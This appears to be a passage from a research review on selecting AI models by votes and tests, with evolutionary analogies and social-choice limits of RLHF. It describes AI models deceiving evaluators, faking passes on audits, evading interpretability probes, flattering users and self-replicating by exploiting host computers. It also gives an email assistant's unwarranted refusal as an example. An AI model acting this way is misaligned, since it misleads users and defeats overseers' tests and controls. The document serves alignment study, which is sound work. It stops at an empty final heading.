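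*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit of such information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy can still lead to better results than people have now. The theorem does not apply to every model that won a vote, because a developer can select a model by its score without the model aiming at the score. A developer choosing among 27 versions also optimises the score far less strongly than a capable system that spends all its effort on raising it.

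### Rejecting models with a test or training them to pass it

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott made the strongest defence of selection in 2025, arguing that using a test to reject finished models is very different from training models to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a review of the wider debate, restates his example of a developer with a list of ideas for training an AI system. Only 10% of these ideas would produce an aligned system. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail.

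Out of 100 candidates, 10 are aligned and 90 are not. Nine aligned and nine misaligned candidates pass the first test, so a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If those 18 take a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's, about 8.1 aligned and 0.9 misaligned candidates remain, which raises the chance to 90%. If the second test has exactly the same errors as the first, all 18 pass again and the chance stays at 50%. On average, the developer has to train between five and six candidates to get one that passes the first test, and about 11 to get one that passes two independent tests.

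Suppose the developer instead penalises failure during training. If a small change would make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change, and nearly every misaligned model will then pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%. Rejecting models after training avoids this because it doesn't change the remaining models.

The argument is sound, but it depends on a test that aligned systems pass more often than misaligned ones. Preference votes may not meet that condition. Suppose misaligned versions flatter people and win a vote 90% of the time, while aligned versions win 50% of the time. Out of the same 100 candidates, 81 misaligned and 5 aligned ones would win. A winner would then have about a 6% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for a version picked at random.

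Even a test that favors aligned candidates may achieve little. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, then passing raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. The candidates may also be less varied than his example implies. If one laboratory produces them all with similar methods, they may all share the same fault, leaving no aligned candidate for the test to select. Each failure would then be evidence that the next candidate will be misaligned too.

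Sometimes it's better to train on a test than to hold it back. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example this is 1:9 multiplied by 9, or even odds. Training on the test might make it worthless as a check, reducing the multiplier from 9 to 1. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model instead of 50%. This could happen if the training shaped a model's values early, before it was capable of faking a pass. Cost matters too, because a company that can afford only one large training run has no other model to use if that one fails the test.

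The disagreement is therefore partly about which tests to train on and which to save. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some and keeping others for evaluation, and stresses that the two groups should not share blind spots. It cites a suggestion by the researcher Neel Nanda about probes, which are small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. A developer could train against one fixed probe, then build a new one to check the result. Nanda is more worried about rebuilding the probe repeatedly during training, because the model might learn to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read.

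Developers who use RLHF have already trained their models on human approval, so a later preference vote is not an independent check on a model's goals. It can still reveal errors in the reward model, as Meta's live test of version 12 did for engagement. The vote is much less likely to reveal a flaw that raters also missed during training.

Saving a test for the end doesn't protect it indefinitely. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers audit a model in many ways, look for the cause of any warning sign, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. It also warns that each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. MacDermott's example avoids this because the developer draws every new idea from the list without regard to earlier results. Engineers who change a training recipe in response to a failed test may fix the problem or only hide its signs, and the model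 passes the test either way.

Anthropic suggests that developers with excellent versions of many different audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three could be misled after a handful of rounds. Simple arithmetic gives similar results. Suppose that every candidate is misaligned and each test wrongly passes one in ten. With two independent tests, one candidate in 100 passes both, so the chance that at least one passes both in 50 attempts is about 40%. With six independent tests, one in a million passes them all, and the chance over 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. But if all six tests depend on how good an answer looks to a person, they may share most of their mistakes and could protect little better than a single test.

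## Theory: is AI development more like breeding or natural selection?

Developers usually build each new version of a model from versions they decided to keep, so the effects of their choices can add up over many rounds, as the effects of selection do over generations of animals. In natural selection, any trait that helps an animal leave more offspring tends to spread, however unpleasant it is for others. In breeding, people decide which animals reproduce, and they have turned wolves into lapdogs this way. Researchers disagree about which process AI development resembles, and so about whether many rounds of selection will make AI more obliging or more dangerous.

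### The case for natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI seems to meet all three, since companies build many different models, reuse data and designs from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks also applies them to web browsers, where Chrome's features spread to its rivals while Internet Explorer died out.

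The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, describes how fast a trait spreads:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) + average change from parent to successor

Here z is the trait and w is how many successors a version leaves, relative to the average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes that happen while people make the successors, weighted by how many successors each version leaves.

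Suppose half of a company's versions flatter users. These versions win more votes, so they leave 1.2 successors each, while the others leave 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and the share that flatter rises from 50% to 60% in one round. If nothing else changes, it passes 98% after ten rounds. But if the developers retrain one in six of the flatterers' successors to stop flattering, the share returns to 50% each round. The formula gives the same answer whether a person or the environment does the selecting, so the three conditions alone aren't enough to predict which traits will spread.

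Hendrycks therefore has to explain why harmful traits would do well, and his explanation is competition. A company that tells its AI agent "don't get caught breaking the law" gives it more options than a rival that says "don't break the law", so he expects the first company to win more often. He also expects agents that are hard to switch off to stay in use longer than agents that are easy to switch off. Companies, he predicts, will cut back on human checks because checking costs money and months may pass without an error.

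He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. Lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, and AI systems that leave people jobless often are too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because people then have less control. This definition is broad enough to include a tractor that replaced farmhands, which makes it easy to show that selfish AI will spread but makes the conclusion less alarming.

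One of Hendrycks's examples depends on much weaker assumptions. A product spreads more easily if it is useful or merely appears to be. When people reward statements they believe are right, a system that knows more than they do can get more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. This requires only that people sometimes can't tell a good answer from a pleasing one, not that the system breaks laws or resists being switched off.

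### The case for breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premise relies on the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, but his conclusion relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody controls reproduction. Dog breeding met all three conditions, yet it made many breeds meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding.

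Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. AI development differs from textbook natural selection partly because companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model doesn't inherit its features from just one or two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once instead of making small changes. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight, because people can predict some of the effects of a change and choose between the results with a purpose in mind. In the flattery example, the retraining that held the share at 50% relied on this kind of foresight.

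Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, but they stress that a domesticated population isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could likewise breed AI systems for killing. A population "goes feral" when it escapes human control and reproduces by itself. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money.

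Their answer on market competition is less convincing for chatbots. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and an airline that didn't provide it could go out of business. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But everyone hears about a plane crash and knows which airline it was, while the woman who put her savings into her friend's restaurant may never connect her loss with the chatbot's advice. Competition for votes therefore puts much less pressure on companies to give good advice than competition for passengers puts on airlines to fly safely.

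Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system could deceive its breeders by hiding selfish aims until it had passed their tests. They reply that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes its conclusion. Their reply holds for deliberate scheming but not for flattery, which can spread without any hidden aim if flattering versions keep winning comparisons.

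### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the journal PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher). *Evolvable AI* distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Developers who choose versions by votes or benchmark scores are breeders in this sense. According to Stuff, the paper recognises that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. But the three researchers doubt that people can keep that control.

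*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their reason, which is a difference between AI and livestock. People bred animals and plants for traits that had no effect on human control. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. Developers, by contrast, will probably breed AI for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks. Humans control other species largely by being more intelligent, so each successful round of breeding would reduce the advantage that keeps the breeder in control.

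People did breed dogs for obedience, which affects how easily they can be controlled, and the institute itself says that domestication made animals more controllable. AI developers also select for obedience when they reward models for following instructions. AI is therefore under selection for both ability and obedience, and the outcome depends on which has more effect when they conflict.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence automatically produces ambition, but skill at chess is useless for anything else. Developers now select models partly for skill at writing and repairing software, which is also useful for breaking into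 computers. Even without ambition, a system with these skills could do more damage when it pursues a badly chosen goal.

Selecting models for ability could also make selecting them for obedience less reliable. A breeder can usually see which puppies bite, but a sufficiently capable model might behave well only during tests. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that a breeder can lose control by breeding for the wrong trait, but their comparison with livestock doesn't show that AI developers will. Developers would lose control this way only if they failed to improve their tests of obedience as fast as their models' abilities.

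The two sides also disagree about where breeding ends and natural selection begins. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that improves coding agents, picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed copy, and tests the copy on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that it is still breeding because people chose the benchmarks. He is right to call this breeding, but it is also the kind of breeding that worries Müller and colleagues, because the benchmarks measure coding ability and nobody has to judge each generation.

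Müller and colleagues add that when companies publish a model's parameters, countless users can copy and modify it, which they think is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without any central plan. He thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will develop the same dangerous traits, just as dogs diverged into many breeds. His argument holds only if the breeders want different things. Thumbs-up clicks, public votes and time spent chatting come from different people on different platforms, but they can all reward a system for being pleasant to talk to.

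The paper also warns that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement. Boudry accepts this and compares the platforms to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He says such harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. That distinction matters for predicting whether AI will fight to survive, but much less for whether selection gives AI human-compatible goals. Cigarettes harmed smokers even though companies designed them deliberately and smokers chose to buy them.

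In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a shorter version of his essay, Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Dog owners usually have to live with the dog they choose. Chatbot users contribute votes and clicks, but a company decides how to count them and which version to keep.

### Judging by outward behaviour

In July 2026, PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They say that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will only be able to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically". A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Developers would judge what a system does without understanding how it works, so they could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off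 between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years, people chose dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics. He accepts that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but he doesn't think the risk is new.

Boudry has shown that breeding can work without an understanding of what goes on inside the organism. He hasn't answered the point about rare failures, and one of his own examples supports it. *The Selfish Machine?* mentions that domesticated potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, which farmers could not have predicted. Rare failures are a bigger problem for AI because one model can affect far more people than a dog with an equally rare fault, which can bite only the people near it. Suppose a model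 gives disastrous advice in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model, it will happen about 100 times.

People giving preference judgements see only a small part of a model's phenotype, meaning its observable behaviour. An Arena voter sees two answers, whereas a dog breeder can watch an animal for years and see how its puppies turn out.

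The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it arises through evolution or training. Boudry replies that current models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot playing a lover only appears to be in love. In biology, he says, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He had argued earlier that deception hurts a model's prospects, because companies respond by retraining it.

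Boudry's claim about deployed models is too strong. When Meta or OpenAI chooses between versions by live tests, the answers people see affect which version survives. If a misleading answer gets more clicks than an honest one, the version that gives it has an advantage, even if it has no sense of self or wish to continue. Retraining counteracts this only when the company notices the deception. His argument is better evidence against a hidden drive to survive than against the spread of misleading behaviour.

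Müller and colleagues also cite recent work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but say it makes a shift to an ecosystem scenario possible. Because people disagree about the danger, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can do harm too, and blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution where countries avoided nuclear power. But he supports banning the release of AI agents that can replicate themselves.

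In a second letter that month, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) tried to make the boundary measurable. They propose checking an AI system for five properties: whether it can copy itself, whether changes persist in later copies, what produces variation, what selection pressures act on it, and what access it has to the outside world. They count benchmarks and engagement among the selection pressures. An ordinary chatbot that a company improves by user votes would already have inheritance, variation and selection, but people would still make the copies. That puts it on the breeding side of the boundary, but doesn't establish whether the company is selecting for the right thing.

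### A simulation of repeated tests

Two papers from 2026 formally model what happens when people keep control but select by an imperfect measure. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of AI models that repeatedly take an alignment test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning any pieces of information that affect its behaviour. Each belief has a test score and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

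In each generation, the models answer test questions that reveal some of their beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and in the simplest version their successors copy all their beliefs exactly. A harmful belief can therefore spread when the same model's other beliefs earn it a high score. Once every model in the population has the harmful belief, biologists would say it has become fixed.

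The outcome depended mostly on ρ, the correlation between a belief's score and its true value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which is 25% when score and value are unrelated and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. With ρ at 0, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%, averaged over 50 runs. With a perfect correlation, it ended at zero. The average test score was nearly the same in both cases, at around 0.4, so scores alone could not have told the two populations apart. Selecting more strictly made the population settle faster but hardly changed what it settled on.

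Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: good ones, neutral ones, and harmful ones that scored on average as well as the good ones. When 10% came from the harmful group, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, meaning harmful but with a good score. Comparing the two figures overstates the growth, because the other two groups would also contain some deceptive beliefs. When each group supplied about a third of the beliefs, the population's average true value ended near zero.

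The most useful part of the study compares ways to improve the test. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own and reduced true value. Gradually making the test better at distinguishing good beliefs from harmful ones lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points compared with an unchanged test, but it also lowered scores. The best results came from combining both changes and letting successors acquire new beliefs at random. The deceptive share then fell by about 9 points and true value rose, with no significant change in scores. Random changes alone mainly raised scores, so they gave selection more variation to act on but did not improve the test.

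These figures don't predict what will happen to a real chatbot. Eicher chose the groups of beliefs and their values, and made the harmful group score as well as the good one. Beliefs in the simulation also act independently, whereas a real model's knowledge and habits affect one another. Eicher didn't test every pair of improvements, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the best result. But the simulation supports one part of the case against relying on breeders, because harmful beliefs became more common when the test was poor, even though people controlled every round of selection and no model tried to survive.

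### When AI systems design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris studies a future in which AI systems design their own successors. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. Harris calls this allocation the program's fitness. People could base it on an automatic measure, such as performance on a computing task, or on their own judgement, for example after talking with the program.

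The model is an infinite tree in which each program leads to its possible successors, with a probability for each. Because a successor can be very different from its parent, a program with high fitness may have descendants with low fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's line is larger, by 4 to 3, and it keeps doubling every generation while A's stays the same size. In the long run, success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth rate of a program's line over many generations.

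Fitness doesn't have to increase over time. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, the whole population gets worse, because people can choose only among the successors that programs design. Harris proves that this doesn't happen if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which can only produce more identical copies. Locked copies preserve earlier successes, much as a company might keep running an old model unchanged. Under these conditions, almost the whole population eventually comes close to the highest fitness that any program can reach.

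That is good news only if the fittest programs are also the best for people. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of how useful it actually is and how well it deceives its evaluators. If a program can maximize both at once, the population ends up as useful and as deceptive as possible. Suppose usefulness is worth up to 10 points and deception up to 5. A fully useful and honest program scores 10, but one that is both fully useful and fully deceptive scores 15 and comes to dominate the population.

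Deception may make a program less useful. If full deception reduces usefulness by 3 points, the deceptive program still wins by 12 to 10, and people get a less useful program than they could have had. If it reduces usefulness by 6 points, the honest program wins by 10 to 9. The breeder is therefore safe only when evaluators can see the loss of usefulness and penalise it more than they reward the deception.

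Harris also shows that if a single bad program could do unlimited damage, the expected outcome might be terrible even when average fitness is high and almost every program is close to the best possible. This is a mathematical version of the concern about rare failures in *Reply to Boudry*.

In the model, programs can't communicate, combine their designs or react to what people do, and people don't change their criteria when they notice a problem. This last limitation matters most for comparing AI development with dog breeding, because Boudry and Friederich's case depends on breeders who notice bad behaviour and select against it. Eicher's simulation suggests that better tests can reduce deception without eliminating it. Harris's theorems also describe what happens after unlimited generations but not how long it takes, whereas Meta's published series of chatbots had 15 versions.

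Harris tentatively concludes that people could reduce the pressure towards deception by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person. Müller and colleagues have a different reason to worry about this solution, which is that objective tests mostly measure ability. A developer who replaces votes with benchmarks may get systems with less pressure to deceive people but, if the comparison with livestock holds, those systems may be harder to control.

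## Theory: combining the judgements of people who disagree

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot. For 60% of users, version A gives 1 more unit of benefit than version B, perhaps because its answers are shorter. For the other 40%, A gives 5 fewer units, because it leaves out a warning they need. If everyone votes for the version that serves them better, A wins by 60 to 40. But users are on average 1.4 units worse off with A, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

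Every voter in this example judged the answers accurately, without being swayed by flattery. The harm comes from adding up the votes, because each vote records which version a person prefers but not by how much.

Even with a million votes, a reward model would only turn A's 60% share into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in A's favour. It would learn the same gap if the 60% gained 5 units and the 40% lost 1, making the average user 2.6 units better off with A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if people simply pick whichever response they prefer, no method can always identify from their choices which responses give the most benefit on average, even with unlimited data.

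### What a reward model does with disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. The reward model still has to give each response a single score, so it combines the raters' views by some rule, whether or not the developer chose one. The researchers show that this rule amounts to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

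This follows because fitting adjusts the scores until every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores rank the responses by their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

As a result, irrelevant options can change the winner. Suppose the example also includes a version C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. That happens to be the better outcome, but a slightly worse copy of A would have strengthened A in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and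 colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but somebody then has to decide which responses count as close.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

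If people differ about every response to the same degree and in the same pattern, the scores still rank responses correctly by average benefit. Errors arise when some responses divide people much more than others. An advantage of the Borda count is that it favours answers most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though critics say this rewards blandness.

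Real reward models can fail in a simpler way, because one set of parameters has to score every response, and improving the fit for some comparisons can worsen it for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model, once fitted, can score one response above another that every rater prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of plausible scores for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, without labelling which comparisons were which. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. Judging each response by the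 low end of its range cut this to 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy on harmless prompts. The method therefore detected a conflict that nobody had labelled, although this conflict came from asking raters two different questions rather than from disagreement between groups of users.

### How much benefit the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, an idea they adapt from the theory of voting:

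distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the method

The distortion reported for each method is the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that users get all the benefit they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they might get only half of it.

They rate each person's benefit from a response between 0 and 1, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately instead of to the whole crowd:

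P(a person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is that person's benefit from a response and k is how sharply people's choices follow their interests.

The formula makes people's choices partly random, which is useful because those with less at stake choose less consistently. In the 60/40 example, when k is 1, people who gain 1 unit from A pick it 73% of the time, and people who lose 5 units pick it 0.7% of the time. A's share is then 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 0.7%, or about 44%, so B wins. But if the 60% who gain from A pick it more than about 83% of the time, A wins again.

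Some loss is unavoidable because the curve flattens. If k is 4.6, a person picks the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, 49 percentage points better than a coin toss. With a preference one-hundredth as strong, they pick the response they prefer only about 1.15 points more often than a coin toss would. A preference 100 times as strong therefore moves the votes only about 43 times as much.

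Gölz and colleagues use this to build a population in which a few people badly need one particular response and everyone else slightly prefers any other. They balance the groups so that every comparison comes out at 50–50. The needed response gives 100/43, or about 2.3, times as much average benefit as the others, but the votes make all the responses look the same, so no method can find it. If each person gives only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

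(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.34 when k is 4.6.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* achieves this limit. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one to the other. The aim of training is a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If people's preferences form a circle, the solution is a mixture of responses. In one of the paper's examples, three groups of nearly equal size favour different responses. A model trained with RLHF always gives the same response, but a tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which one it gives. The Nash solution gives each response about a third of the time.

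The table compares the worst cases when k is 4.6. "Drift" is how far training may move a model from its starting point, which the RLHF penalty limits.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | at most 2.34 | at most 2.34 |
| Standard RLHF | can exceed 2.34, but not 5.5 | no such cap; can grow exponentially with k |

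RLHF does worse because a response's score depends on which responses it was compared with. Suppose that almost all the comparisons set response a or b against c, an expert's answer that the model would almost never write. For 95% of people, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.22 and b is worth nothing. For the other 5%, b is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 5.9% of the time and a only 5.0%, because the minority reliably picks b. RLHF therefore gives b the higher score. Training can't move the model far enough to write c, so it learns to write b, although a would benefit the average person about four times as much. Nash learning compares a with b directly, predicts that people would pick a about 70% of the time, and chooses a.

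These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed models lose this much. The exponential result relies on raters comparing responses very different from those the model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters compare the model's own typical answers, as InstructGPT's raters did. They also point out that Arena's ranking uses the same kind of fit as RLHF, so its top model could be much worse for the average user than the best model. The theory gives no upper limit on that gap for some ways of choosing which models to pair, and Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

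A low distortion protects the average user but not any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to a system that is told which groups each user belongs to and can answer them differently. They prove that it can meet the same distortion limit for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than writing an answer, but the test used ratings held out of training, rather than more votes, to measure benefit.

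### Learning how much people care

Other remedies are meant to recover the information that a single vote leaves out. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain assumptions, reveal what types of people make up a population and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can have a similar effect. The time someone takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel. Many developers instead record only the majority's choice before they train a reward model, which treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

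Even if developers knew how much people cared, they would still have to decide how to combine their preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A developer could avoid the choice by training a separate reward model for each group or user, but the survey warns that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe.

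*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developers who can't afford to ask everyone, so they let an AI model guess the remaining votes. The developer first sets explicitly how much priority to give to a chosen group and to the people whose votes the AI guesses badly. The method doesn't determine what these priorities should be, but uses them to choose whose real votes to buy. In tests on invented users, buying 20% of the votes closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and training on all the true votes.

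### Preferences and values

All these methods assume that preferences are the right thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the "preferentist" approach and divide it into four claims:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent, including an AI system, should maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are.
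- Aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as general principles. Their central objection is that preferences are "thin", because they only rank one option above another, while "thick" values such as honesty or health also describe what is good about an option. People construct their preferences from such values, often at the moment of choosing, so a record of choices may not show what they would want in a new situation.

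*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles a teacher's email. It refuses a student's request for more time after a family emergency because the teacher has refused such requests before. The teacher would have agreed this time, because concern for the student outweighed consistency. The assistant had a correct record of the teacher's choices but not of the reasons for them.

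Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. The woman deciding whether to invest in her friend's restaurant may care about both loyalty and financial security without a fixed rate of exchange between them. This objection also applies to the 60/40 example, where the figure of −1.4 is meaningful only if one person's gain can offset another's loss, and to distortion as a measure, which relies on the same kind of sum.

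They still think reward models can be useful. For buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality, and a single score can work well. A single score is inadequate for an assistant that helps someone across many parts of life for years. They argue that such an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

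AI researchers have mostly not made this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. According to Hegemann and colleagues, the review found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample probably exaggerates how common this is, because it includes only papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models from human feedback, including those by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues. Researchers who cite these works are more likely than others to work with preferences.

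### When AI changes what people want

Preferences are an even weaker standard if the system can alter them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and lasting values, and that all of them change as people interact with the world. In experiments the paper cites, people came to like an option more after choosing it, or chose a different medical treatment when the same odds were described as the chance of survival instead of the chance of death. On this view, even asking someone to compare two answers can influence what they prefer.

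An AI system could therefore win approval either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. Suppose a chatbot's flattery gradually makes users less tolerant of criticism. They will rate the next flattering version more highly, and the developer will see only rising approval. Kanwal and Tran want developers to judge how a system affects preferences over time, including whether people would endorse the changes on reflection and whether manipulation caused them. Most of their evidence comes from research on people and older technologies, so it makes this feedback loop plausible but doesn't show how strong it is for chatbots.

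Their proposal also requires somebody to distinguish good changes in people's preferences from bad ones. Teachers and manipulators both change what people want, and asking people afterwards may not reveal which kind of change occurred, because successful manipulation can leave its victims content. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to make this distinction.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would set some standards in advance because, they argue, people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward reassurance when they rate an answer. In their view, AI should aim at competence and adapt to different people's values only within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would judge a business plan by whether the business survives rather than whether the rater liked it. In the restaurant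 case, they would check the result two years later.

They explain that honesty has to be a limit, not just one goal among several, because a system that aims only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For instance, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works because this can make patients more likely to stick to it. Unlike a flatterer, such a system would lie to help people rather than to win their approval.

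### Why preferences are hard to replace

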